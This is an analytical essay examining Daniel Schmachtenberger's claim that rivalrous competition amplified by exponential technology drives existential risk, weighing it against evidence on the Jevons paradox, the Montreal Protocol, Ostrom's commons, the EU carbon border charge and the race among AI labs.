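# Rivalrous dynamics as a generator function of existential risk: Daniel Schmachtenberger's argument

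## What Schmachtenberger claims, and the causes of risk he lists

Daniel Schmachtenberger is a social philosopher who argues that nuclear war, engineered pandemics, ecological collapse, AI and other dangers grow out of a few shared causes, though most researchers study them separately. He puts competition first among these causes, arguing that groups that try to win at one another's expense, and keep acquiring stronger technology to do it, will eventually wreck the world they are competing over. He presents this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but he often doesn't distinguish such risks from catastrophes that people could survive and rebuild after.

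In a 2019 interview, the former business executive Jim Rutt introduced Schmachtenberger as a co-founder of the company Neurohacker Collective and its director of research and development. Schmachtenberger is also a founding member of the Consilience Project, an online publication that Rutt later described on The Jim Rutt Show as part journalism and part education. Its website was live by June 2021, when the Gurteen Knowledge Blog (2021) announced it. Its parent body is the nonprofit Civilization Research Institute, and The Consilience Project's *About the Project* gives his role as project strategy. The project no longer publishes regularly. Its essays carry no individual bylines, so they are evidence of the institute's views and only indirectly of his.

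Schmachtenberger has made the claim mostly in speech. The shortest version is an undated page on his website, Civilization Emerging, titled *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*. He explains the argument at much greater length in a three-part interview with the podcast Future Thinkers. It probably dates from 2018, because he mentions the Cambridge Analytica affair as news since their previous conversation, which was released on 16 October 2017 (Future Thinkers, 2017). All three parts were out by 1 February 2019, when Prljic (2019) recommended them to a web forum in *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*. The conversation with Rutt followed on 12 August 2019 as The Jim Rutt Show's *EP7 Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Evolution of Technology* (2019). The show's *Transcript of Episode 7* is a rough text that neither man has revised.

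### The vocabulary

Schmachtenberger uses "generator function" to mean an underlying cause that keeps producing many different risks. The term is unrelated to generating functions in mathematics. In his view, people who remove one risk but leave its cause in place should expect another soon after.

Rivalrous dynamics, or win-lose games, are competition in which one group seeks gains that can come at the expense of another group or of shared resources. Schmachtenberger starts from economists' narrower sense of the word, in which a good is rivalrous if one person's use of it denies it to others. He told Future Thinkers that a supermarket with about 200 trolleys can serve 10,000 customers a month because nobody takes one home. This arrangement is non-rivalrous because one shopper's use of a trolley doesn't deprive the next shopper of one. In an anti-rivalrous arrangement, each party's gain must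 also raise the welfare of the others, as when shared transport takes someone to a workshop where they make things that everybody can use.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as smoke from a factory. Exponential technology is technology whose power compounds because each advance helps produce the next. A system is self-terminating if its normal operation destroys the conditions it needs to continue.

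The remaining concept is the multipolar trap, a situation in which each actor's best choice leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it. Schmachtenberger illustrates it with two tribes beside a forest. Both would like the forest to stand, but each expects that if it holds back, the other will fell the trees anyway and use the timber against it in trade or war. So both cut as fast as they can, and they end up with no forest and no advantage over each other. *Metacrisis*, an overview of the ideas around him, traces the term's popularity to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which is why many writers call it "Moloch".

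"Metacrisis" is the claim that today's separate global crises share underlying causes, and that people must address them through those causes. A "polycrisis" requires only that several crises make one another worse. The word "metacrisis" is older than Schmachtenberger's use of it. The economists David Lane and Dimitri van der Leeuw wrote in 2011 of a "meta-crisis" arising from the way society organises innovation, and a 2015 anthology of philosophical theory gave the term a more inward meaning, concerning culture and how people make sense of the world. Schmachtenberger shifted the emphasis to incentives. He reasons that a company that adopts a wiser culture still loses to a reckless competitor if the market rewards recklessness.

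### Two causes, or three, or one

He states his central claim on the website: "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." He adds that rivalry lies behind almost everything harmful that people have done. He argues that since nobody can withdraw the technology, people must either learn to play anti-rivalrous games or come to an end.

He also names a second cause, of a different kind: "complicated systems subsuming their complex substrate". Roughly, this means that the built world is consuming the living world that supports it, and both are becoming more fragile in the process. According to the site, these two generator functions account for every existential and catastrophic risk that humans cause.

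He traces both to a gap in knowledge. Science has supplied a well-grounded theory of causation, and with it great power to change things, but people have no comparably grounded theory of choice, by which he means ethics, to guide how they use that power. They have defaulted to game theory instead. Whoever can pay for a technology decides what it is for, and they mostly want it in order to win.

The third cause of risk Schmachtenberger lists in the Rutt interview is that breaking things is easier than building them, which he links to the second law of thermodynamics. He then makes a rather different point, that people's solutions tend to create worse problems than the ones they solve. Inventors define a problem by one or two measures. Their solution has to be bigger or faster than the problem to overcome it, and it also affects everything those measures leave out. The plough relieved local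 famines but later caused desertification and species loss. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but led to oil spills, wars over oil and climate change.

Schmachtenberger observes that a technology's side effects are harder to foresee than its intended effects. He likens inventing a technology to a problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and checking that it will do no long-term harm to a problem labelled NP-hard, which means that no fast general method for solving it is known. This is an analogy, since he defines no computational problem to which the label could apply, and his observation doesn't depend on it.

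It is unclear whether the harms really are larger, and Schmachtenberger offers no common measure for weighing famine against desertification. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) tries to make the case with many examples, including the environmental movement, arms control and the war on drugs, and concludes that humanity's best efforts have done net harm. Some of the examples are persuasive, such as the Cold War treaties that shifted the contest from the number of warheads to the missiles that carry them. But *Reality Check* mostly judges by totals, and a rising total can hide a solved problem. It mentions the campaigns against leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that thinned the ozone layer, before observing that chemical pollution as a whole kept growing. Leaded petrol has since disappeared from the world's filling stations, and the ozone layer is recovering.

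Schmachtenberger has given other versions of the list. A longer overview on Civilization Emerging also lists perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decision-making, and limits the claim to "[Almost] all" catastrophic risks. He described the problem to Future Thinkers as a failure of collective intelligence to grow with the size of a group. By 2023, when he spoke to Nate Hagens, a former Wall Street financier who hosts The Great Simplification, he traced the problem to a single root, the pursuit of narrow goals, with economic growth as one of its effects. These versions overlap and may all describe the same problem at different depths. But the number of causes varies between them, and an objection to one version may not apply to another.

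### The house and the forest

Schmachtenberger explains his claim about complicated and complex systems most fully in the Future Thinkers interview. He calls a system complex if it evolves, organises itself and repairs itself. A complicated system is designed and assembled from outside, and does not repair itself. A forest, unlike a house, grows back after a fire. He told Rutt that people turn a tree, which is complex, into planks, which are simple, and then turn planks into a house, which is complicated, and that each conversion replaces something that can heal with something that cannot.

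The conversion is dangerous, he says, because the loop is open. In a forest, one creature's waste is another's food, so nothing piles up or runs out. Industry takes materials from one place and leaves them in another. Its extraction is open-loop when it takes materials faster than they renew and discards waste faster than the surroundings can absorb it. This depletes fish, old-growth timber or oil, and causes carbon dioxide to accumulate in the air, plastic in the sea, or nitrogen in river deltas. He treats depletion and accumulation as two effects of the same fault, and defines toxicity as either one when it results from an open loop.

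Schmachtenberger says designed things have open loops because their designers aim at only a few purposes. His example is the laptop he was speaking on. Its makers worked on speed and size, and did not consider his eyesight, his posture or the land around the mines that supplied the metal. He argues that evolution does not leave out such effects, because over time a creature's effects on its surroundings also affect its own survival.

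Schmachtenberger argues that as the built world grows, its parts come to depend on one another across the globe. Making the laptop took six continents, for example, so a failure on one can stop production on the others. People push ever more energy and activity through this brittle network. Meanwhile, the biosphere loses the diversity that let it absorb shocks, until changes it used to damp begin to reinforce themselves. He concludes that if the complicated built world keeps growing at the expense of the complex biosphere, both will eventually fail.

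This is largely right as a description of industrial materials, and the pairing of depletion with pollution is useful, but the underlying contrast with nature is weaker. It compares a forest with a house, when a city would be a better comparison. A forest can regrow after a fire even though the individual burnt trees do not come back. Cities can regrow too, as London did after 1666, because the people who live in them are part of the system. Nature also leaves some loops open. Coal exists because ancient forests buried carbon faster than anything decomposed it, and the oxygen in the air began as a waste product that microbes released until it transformed the planet. Living systems can run open loops for millions of years, so the real difference in the industrial case may be speed.

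For historical support, Schmachtenberger told Rutt that his picture is one way of thinking about Joseph Tainter's work on the collapse of complex societies, and on the website he relates it to the failure of all previous civilizations. Tainter, an archaeologist, did argue in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies undermine themselves, but he described a different process. They meet each new problem by adding officials, specialists and infrastructure, and each addition takes more resources and achieves less, until a shock arrives and a simpler life becomes preferable. Tainter's "complexity" is close to what Schmachtenberger calls complicated. Tainter's argument concerns the running costs of institutions, and he was sceptical of explanations that rest on exhausted resources. His book therefore supports the point about solutions that create problems more than the one about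 open loops. "All previous civilizations" is also too broad, since Byzantium, which Schmachtenberger named to Future Thinkers among the societies that brought about their own end, fell to an Ottoman army.

### Does efficiency make things worse?

Schmachtenberger uses the Jevons paradox to answer the objection that better technology can do more with less, so extraction could shrink while people stay prosperous. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Schmachtenberger extends this to energy in general. He told Rutt that a 20% gain in energy efficiency increases total energy use instead of cutting it by 20%, because it makes new markets profitable.

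In the 2023 conversation, Hagens said that energy efficiency has risen by 36% since 1990 and energy use by 63%. The magazine GEO ExPro gives the same 36% and treats efficiency as the world's economic output per unit of energy. By that definition, output is efficiency multiplied by energy use, so world output rose by about 122% (1.36 × 1.63 ≈ 2.22). Population grew by about half over the same period, so energy use per person rose by less than a tenth.

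Rising efficiency beside rising use is what one would see if efficiency caused the increase. It is also what one would see if the economy grew for other reasons and efficiency held consumption down. Economists separate these cases by measuring rebound, the share of the expected saving that extra use eats up:

rebound = 1 − (energy actually saved ÷ energy saving expected)

At 0% rebound the whole saving remains, at 100% none does, and above 100% the gain in efficiency has raised total consumption, which economists call backfire. The strong form of the paradox is the claim that backfire occurs. Calculating rebound requires knowing how much output would have grown if efficiency had not improved. Hagens does not give that figure, so his numbers are consistent with any of the following answers.

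| Growth in output, and so in energy use, had efficiency stood still | Energy saved by the efficiency gain, as a share of 1990 use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 122% | 59% | 0% |
| 90% | 27% | 46% |
| 63% | none | 100% |
| 40% | −23% (extra use) | 162% |

Backfire occurred only if the efficiency gain itself made the world economy more than 36% larger than it would otherwise have been. This is possible, but it can't be inferred from the two percentages.

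Some researchers defend the strong claim. Garrett (2014), in *Rebound, Backfire, and the Jevons Paradox*, calls efficiency the driving force of growing energy consumption, while acknowledging that many economists expect only a weak rebound. Blair Fix argues in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024) that savings that are real for one household can backfire for society. Recent estimates of rebound are higher than economists used to expect, but most fall short of backfire. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021) and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. In the same year, Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern used American data to estimate a rebound of around 100% after four years. The methods behind these estimates differ considerably, but the results do not support the Civilization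 Research Institute's claim that the paradox is "empirically validated" as a general rule that efficiency raises total use.

Schmachtenberger's point about open-loop extraction doesn't depend on this claim. It requires only that total use keep rising, and use rose 63%, whatever the cause. Without the claim, though, he can't conclude that efficiency is bound to make matters worse. When rebound cancels between half and all of the savings, efficiency is a weak remedy by itself, but it is more promising if something such as a tax or a cap keeps the savings from going into new consumption. Hagens himself allows for this, since he ties the paradox to economies that pursue growth and expects efficiency to become valuable once growth ends.

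### Why nobody closes the loop alone

Earlier in the same conversation, Schmachtenberger explains to Hagens why open loops persist even where people know how to close them. Suppose a copper producer paid the full cost of its metal by recycling instead of mining fresh ore where possible, and by preventing all the pollution that existing methods can prevent. Its prices would rise, and it would lose its customers to competitors who leave those costs to the river and the people downstream. He concludes that no producer can pay the full cost unless they all do. The mine is in the same position as the tribe beside the forest, and a multipolar trap sustains extraction that had looked like an engineering fault.

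Competition keeps firms from adopting a clean method only where that method costs more. Smelters recycle aluminium without any treaty because melting scrap takes a small fraction of the energy needed to make new metal. Loops can also stay open without competition. Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, in an economy where no rival firm could have undercut them for sparing it. Schmachtenberger might answer that the Soviet Union was competing with the West. But planners who measure success in tonnes of cotton will overlook a sea whether or not they have rivals. This is his own point about narrow goals, and it suggests that ending rivalry would not by itself close the loops.

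## From win-lose games to self-termination: the argument and its premises

Rivalry may not explain every open loop, but Schmachtenberger's central claim concerns what happens when rivals keep acquiring better technology. He has never set the claim out as a formal proof. The interviews with Future Thinkers and with Rutt support a reconstruction in five premises:

1. Rivalrous games harm the losers or the commons that everyone shares.
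2. Rivals copy every successful advantage, so the power available to all of them keeps rising, and nobody can stop it.
3. Harm grows with power.
4. The planet can absorb only so much harm.
5. Neither markets nor states can break the link between rivalry and harm, so only a civilization of anti-rivalrous systems can last.

### When competition does harm

Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that players in a win-lose game harm their rivals by trying to make them lose. They also damage things outside the game by polluting, extracting scarce resources and spreading false information to protect an advantage.

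But competition often helps outsiders. When two bakers compete on price, both may earn less, but the town gets cheaper bread. Schmachtenberger's definition allows for this, since he calls a game rivalrous if one side's gain *can* come at someone's expense, whereas the premise is that harm does occur. He would answer that players pursue narrow goals and neglect everything else. He puts the world's economic activity at about 70 trillion dollars and says that nearly all of it does harm somewhere along the supply chain. That may be true, but a small harm that heals can't end a civilization, so his argument needs harms that accumulate or a single harm large enough to be fatal.

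The phrase "win-lose" is also a problem for the argument, because in a strictly zero-sum game one player's gain equals the other's loss, so the game cannot ruin both. The argument therefore depends on games in which both players can lose, such as the one between the two tribes beside the forest. Suppose each tribe scores 3 if both spare the trees and 1 if both fell them. If only one tribe fells them, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each tribe does better by felling, whatever the other does, but if both do so, their combined score drops from 6 to 2.

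Schmachtenberger comes close to this when he warns that win-lose games eventually become "omni lose lose". It would be more exact to say that war and overuse have always involved shared losses, and that technology has made those losses larger. The distinction affects the remedy, because people could limit the shared losses while still competing.

### Why power keeps rising

On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger compared people with lions to explain what technology changes. He credited much of the idea to Forrest Landry. Mutations arise at similar rates in lions and gazelles. When lions get slightly faster, they catch the slowest gazelles. The faster gazelles breed, so the next generation is faster too. Because the two species keep pace, they can compete for millions of years without either destroying the other.

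A person who understands why a sharp stone cuts can make a sharper one the same day, without waiting for a mutation. Schmachtenberger compares this to a lion that becomes a thousand times faster before gazelles can adapt, eats them all and then starves. Technology also upsets the balance of power among humans. The strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as the average one, but Schmachtenberger estimates that a president's capacity to kill is billions or trillions of times an ordinary citizen's.

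Schmachtenberger makes the starvation at the end of the story sound more certain than it is. After the brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s, it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, then lived on lizards. A predator that overwhelms its prey can deplete its ecosystem for a long time without dying out.

Schmachtenberger uses the lion to explain how people can overwhelm the rest of nature, but he needs a separate mechanism to explain why human rivals keep arming. His answer is copying. Once someone uses a new weapon or technique, others see it, work out how to make it and improve on it, which is easier than inventing it. The first user loses the lead, and everyone ends up more powerful than before. A society can't safely abstain either, because warlike cultures killed or absorbed the peaceful ones. Andrew Bard Schmookler had argued much the same in *The Parable of the Tribes*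 (1984). The essay *Evolve Beyond Civilization* quotes his comparison of power to a disease that spreads through any system of competing societies.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence against an unstoppable ratchet. Eighty years after the first one, only nine states have them. South Africa dismantled its own, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Schmachtenberger replies that governments sign arms treaties expecting the other side to cheat, and prepare to cheat themselves. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded a secret weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He also argues that newer technologies, such as drones and gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population), will put catastrophic power in the hands of small groups. A nuclear programme needs large plants that inspectors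 can find, while a small laboratory is much easier to hide. The ratchet is therefore a strong tendency, but people have sometimes held it back, mostly where the technology was expensive and easy to detect.

### From growing harm to certain collapse

Schmachtenberger asked Rutt to imagine that the goodness of human choices follows a bell curve, as it always has. If people stay the same while the power behind each choice multiplies, the bad choices eventually become fatal.

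But people also use power to prevent harm. They eradicated smallpox, and Americans have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by more than nine-tenths since 1980 while their economy roughly tripled. Schmachtenberger accepts that technology is making some things exponentially better. He expects the things that are getting worse to end the present era first, but he doesn't measure either trend.

His premise that the planet is finite is better supported. He told Rutt that overuse led to booms and busts in the past. For example, firms polluted a river until the fish died, and then somebody made money selling water purifiers. With more people, each more powerful, the bust could be too deep to recover from. But the existence of a limit does not guarantee that anyone will cross it, so this premise alone does not establish his claim on Civilization Emerging that a civilization that leaves the causes of risk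 in place will "inexorably self-terminate".

Collapse is certain in the long run if the yearly risk stays constant, but not if the risk falls fast enough. The following figures are illustrations, not estimates. If a civilization has a 1% chance of collapse every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 69 years and approaches zero in the long run. If the 1% instead declines steadily, halving every 50 years, the yearly risks add up to only about 0.73 over all future time, and the chance of never collapsing is about 48%.

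In general, if p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the risks in successive years, given survival until then:

chance of never collapsing = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As long as no single year brings certain collapse, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. If the risk falls too slowly, the sum is infinite and the product is zero. The middle column below shows a risk that starts at 1% and takes 100 years to halve, then 200 more to halve again, then 400.

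| Years survived | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls ever more slowly | Risk halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 66% | 69% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 58% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 17% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 48% |
| For ever | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The slow decline resembles the principle that human ventures, including civilizations, become more likely to last the longer they have lasted. Roman (2023), in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, recounts how the writer Nassim Taleb generalised this principle from a joke about comedians' careers. In its usual mathematical form, the principle still implies that eventual collapse is certain.

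Self-termination is therefore "inexorable" only if the yearly risks don't shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Schmachtenberger believes they are growing, and he may be right about the coming decades. But this is a forecast about particular dangers, and it doesn't follow from rivalry and a finite planet alone. People might shrink the risks while remaining rivals. Luke Kemp, who studied the rise and fall of more than 400 societies, makes the weaker claim that self-termination is the most likely outcome (quoted in Carrington 2025, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*).

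### A carbon tax and a tariff

The argument then depends on whether existing institutions can reduce the danger. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt made the moderate case for breaking money's hold over politics, by constitutional amendment if necessary, making polluters pay for the damage they do, and managing commons along the lines the political economist Elinor Ostrom described. Schmachtenberger replied that this was "formally impossible".

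Schmachtenberger argues that markets without regulation fall into multipolar traps like the copper producer's. One reason to have states is that they can force everyone to keep an agreement. But the politicians, judges and lobbyists who run a state have their own careers and incomes to protect, a problem economists study in public choice theory.

Rutt gave the example of a carbon tax that would start at $50 a ton and rise by $10 a year for 15 years, to $200. Schmachtenberger objected that countries without the tax would get ahead of those with it. Rutt suggested a matching tariff on imports as a partial fix, so that Chinese goods would bear the same charge as American ones. Schmachtenberger answered that Brazil or Russia would buy the Chinese goods instead, that China would keep growing, and that voters in the taxing country would demand repeal.

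He also expected opposition at home, where companies that stood to lose would fund the other candidate or move their headquarters abroad. Campaign finance reform would meet the same opposition. He said that "economics is deeper than law is in the stack of power". Rutt cited Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) in support, which explains why a small group with much at stake usually defeats a large group whose members each have little to lose.

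These are good reasons to expect reform to fail often, but they don't prove it impossible. In the forest game, a fine of 2 points for felling trees changes the outcome. If the other tribe spares the forest, a tribe that fells now scores 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 it gets by sparing the forest too. If the other tribe fells, felling scores −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by sparing. Both tribes therefore spare the trees, though they are as selfish as before. Whether anyone can impose the fine remains a practical question.

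### Three attempts to escape the trap

Governments imposed something like it in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC, later traced them mainly to eastern China, and saw them fall after the discovery became public.

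The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), although weather also affects its size in any single year. The HFCs that replaced CFCs at first seemed to support Schmachtenberger's view that solutions create new problems, because they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments then amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce HFCs too, which the International Ozone Commission says should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* reports that leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products, together with space debris, could still delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s.

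Rival states and profit-seeking firms can escape a global trap, as they did when they phased out CFCs. It helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from selling replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, and many more people would lose money by cutting it.

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that protected a commons without a powerful state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear boundaries, rules that the users helped to make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and rose with repeated offences. Schmachtenberger never addressed her work directly in the conversation, though his own account of why cheating fails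 in a tribe depends on similar monitoring. He could object that the communities she studied had at most about 15,000 members, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to manage the atmosphere the same way. But her cases refute the idea that people must give up competition or private property to protect a commons, since Törbel's farmers owned their cows and their fields.

The European Union is now trying Rutt's tariff. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. It has applied in full since January 2026, but importers have not yet paid. They can start buying certificates for 2026 imports on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). On 1 December 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417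 products from 2028, with an emergency brake for price spikes (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). Both bodies must still adopt the change.

Other countries have not simply defected. The EU deducts from its carbon border charge any carbon price that producers have already paid abroad, so a government that prices carbon at home can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. Haas (2026) notes in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that the EU explicitly recognises Turkey's emissions trading system. India and South Africa, however, have repeatedly condemned the charge as unilateral, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

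Figures for China show a weakness close to the one Schmachtenberger described. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), published by the climate campaign group Sandbag, estimates that Chinese goods will incur €1.385 billion a year in fees by 2034 if they are as carbon-intensive as the national average. If China sends Europe only its cleanest goods, the fees fall to €303 million, and its exporters make a net gain of €147 million because European prices rise. The flat steel that the charge covers is only 0.8% of China's output, so a few clean mills could supply Europe while the others kept producing as before.

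His warning about money and law has some support too. The EU designed the border charge to replace the free pollution permits it gives its own industry. Yet *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026) reports that in 2026 both the European Commission and the Parliament's lead negotiator, Peter Liese, proposed increasing the free permits. Liese argues that industry needs the money to decarbonise. If adopted, the proposals would weaken the carbon price at home while the charge on imports expands.

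There may be a way out that requires less cooperation. *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?* uses game theory to argue that some states will never do their part on climate, and concludes that the only feasible solution is an extremely cheap source of clean energy. States would then choose clean energy out of self-interest. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, largely because manufacturers were competing fiercely.

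### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but he states his conditions explicitly. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible acts, no global authority can reliably solve coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them too.

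Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He also separates dangers that Schmachtenberger groups together. One is a weapon so easy to make that a single murderous person could destroy a city. Another is a technology that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, and a third would let millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to disaster. The last two are multipolar traps, but the first could ruin a society with hardly any rivalry in it. Schmachtenberger's example of a person with a gene-drive weapon wired to a dead man's switch is of the first kind.

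Bostrom considers intensive surveillance and stronger global government as possible protections, but warns that both could be abused. Schmachtenberger rejects the surveillance state, which he calls "the China strategy". He predicts that it would stifle innovation and fail to keep up with a changing world.

### The anti-rivalrous remedy

Schmachtenberger would instead have neighbours watch one another. On The Jim Rutt Show he argued that in a tribe or village, people see what everyone is doing, so they seldom gain by lying. They also notice when someone is becoming dangerous and can look after that person. He wants larger societies to recover this transparency through open accounts and close local ties, so that nobody benefits from hiding or falsifying information. He does not explain in detail how to do this among millions of strangers.

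He also wants shared access in place of private possession, and told Rutt that he knows of no model that works "as long as there's private property". The analogy is with the body, where organs don't keep resources only for themselves and bones store calcium for the whole body. If people shared transport and workshops, they would earn esteem by what they created. He expects less rivalry over creative work than over wealth, because nobody can rank Dalí against Escher the way they can rank two fortunes.

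His main example is the car, which he says stands idle 95% of the time. He says a shared fleet large enough for the busiest hour, with some spare for repairs, could be about a twentieth the size of today's. But that fraction matches average use. Far more than a twentieth of cars may be on the road at rush hour, so the fleet would have to be larger unless passengers shared rides. Sharing would still save a lot of metal, but it would help less with goods that nobody can make more of, such as a house with a particular view or the attention of an audience.

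Schmachtenberger relies on voluntary adoption to spread the system. A small group would build a working prototype of a whole civilization. Its members would waste no effort on secrecy or sabotage, so they would solve problems that outsiders could not and export the solutions. Outsiders would come to depend on these solutions and then copy the group's methods. He argues that better coordination is the only advantage that rivals cannot use as a weapon, because they would stop being rivals by adopting it.

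History suggests otherwise, even by his account. Members of armies and companies cooperate with each other to beat rivals, and he told Rutt that earlier advances in coordination had made groups better at beating outsiders. A new method of cooperation would avoid being used this way only if it worked solely for people who extended it to everyone, and he has not described such a method.

No full prototype exists. Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that today's experimental communities still buy computers from Apple and fly on Boeing aircraft. Rutt said that Game B, his circle's earlier attempt to design a new kind of society, had failed because its members could not find a credible route to it from the present system.

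Broken institutions would also have to carry out much of the reform. Legislatures would have to change property law, and companies would have to open their accounts, although Schmachtenberger regards both as captured by the incentives he wants to remove. He hopes to avoid this problem by building a new system instead of repairing the old one. But the builders would need land, money and legal protection from the state around them, and by his own account armed neighbours usually destroy peaceful societies. The experiment could therefore begin only if existing states were able to shelter it for decades, which would make them more capable of reform than he allows.

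## How the claim is applied to the AI race

Schmachtenberger doubts that civilization has decades to spare, in large part because of AI. He explained why in two conversations in 2023. Science communicator Liv Boeree released the first, *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (2023), on 30 March. The second, with Nate Hagens, followed on 17 May in The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023). He returned to the subject with Hagens in The Great Simplification (2024).

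Schmachtenberger argues that rivals cannot refuse a technology that gives an advantage, that AI speeds up every other kind of competition and extraction, and that the market already behaves like an AI with the wrong goal.

### The tool nobody can refuse

Schmachtenberger illustrates the first claim with the plough. Some cultures hunted buffalo but revered them, and would not castrate an animal and whip it all day to make it pull a plough. Their neighbours who did so grew more food, had more children and survived bad winters. He concludes that a technology becomes "obligate" if it gives a competitive advantage, because people without it lose to those who use it. He thinks AI has already reached this point in high-speed trading, where a person without it can't compete.

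Schmachtenberger mentions the Amish as an extreme case of refusing technology. They farm without tractors, yet there are about 400,000 of them in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. They can refuse because a state with modern weapons protects them. But groups that must defend themselves or sell in an open market, such as great powers and AI companies, have to adopt new technology.

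Schmachtenberger also argues that the least cautious companies tend to lead. A firm that plays down the risks of its product gets to market first and spends its early revenue on lobbying and publicity, while a firm that takes the risks seriously spends its money on analysis and may conclude that it should not sell anything.

Schmachtenberger's main evidence is the history of the AI labs. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, partly to counterbalance Google's DeepMind. Some of its staff then left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic. Anthropic needed money to build the systems it wanted to study, so it took $300 million from Google and joined the race. By 2024 he was repeating a joke that the fastest way to increase AI risk is to start an AI safety organisation. He wrongly told Hagens that Microsoft wholly owned OpenAI, but the pattern he describes is real.

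Elon Musk's behavior also fits the argument. Schmachtenberger describes a clip in which Musk says the thought of an AI apocalypse used to depress him, until he decided he would like to be around to see it. Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and less than four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

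The people who run AI labs argue that nobody can stop AI, that whoever first builds a system with general human ability may rule everyone else forever, and that they must therefore be first. Schmachtenberger calls this the most intense case of motivated reasoning he has seen. He notes that each lab leader concludes that they are the best person for the job, and says that none proposes to help a better-qualified rival. However, OpenAI's 2018 charter did promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building such a system first, and to assist it instead, though OpenAI has never invoked this promise.

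### An accelerant

In the 2023 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger says that AI is "not a risk within the metacrisis" but an accelerant of all the other risks. AI can improve drones, drugs, propaganda, financial trading and the design of the chips that run AI, because people make all of these by thinking, and AI does some of the thinking. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, doesn't make its owner better at bioengineering. He calls AI "omni use", by analogy with "dual use", military planners' term for technology with both civilian and military applications.

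One of Schmachtenberger's examples is that software for discovering drugs could also discover chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had already tried this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They changed a program that normally penalised toxic molecules so that it rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not synthesise any of the molecules, and synthesis remains a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to make them.

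Schmachtenberger expects AI to speed up extraction through the Jevons paradox, as cheaper mining makes more deposits of metal or oil worth extracting. In 2024 he said that 92% of oil companies had major contracts with AI firms, but he named no source for the figure. He considers faster extraction a bigger problem than the power that AI itself consumes. He told Hagens that the world's data centres use more energy than all but 16 countries, which is true only of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

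If AI sped up everything equally, it would not change the balance between harm and protection. A program that helps an attacker find a flaw in a bank's software also helps the bank repair it first. Schmachtenberger therefore needs a reason why AI would increase harm more than protection, and his best one is his earlier point that breaking things is easier than building them. This is persuasive for pathogens, which can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, but less so for mining, because a government that can tax or cap extraction today can still do so when extraction gets cheaper.

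### Is the market already a misaligned AI?

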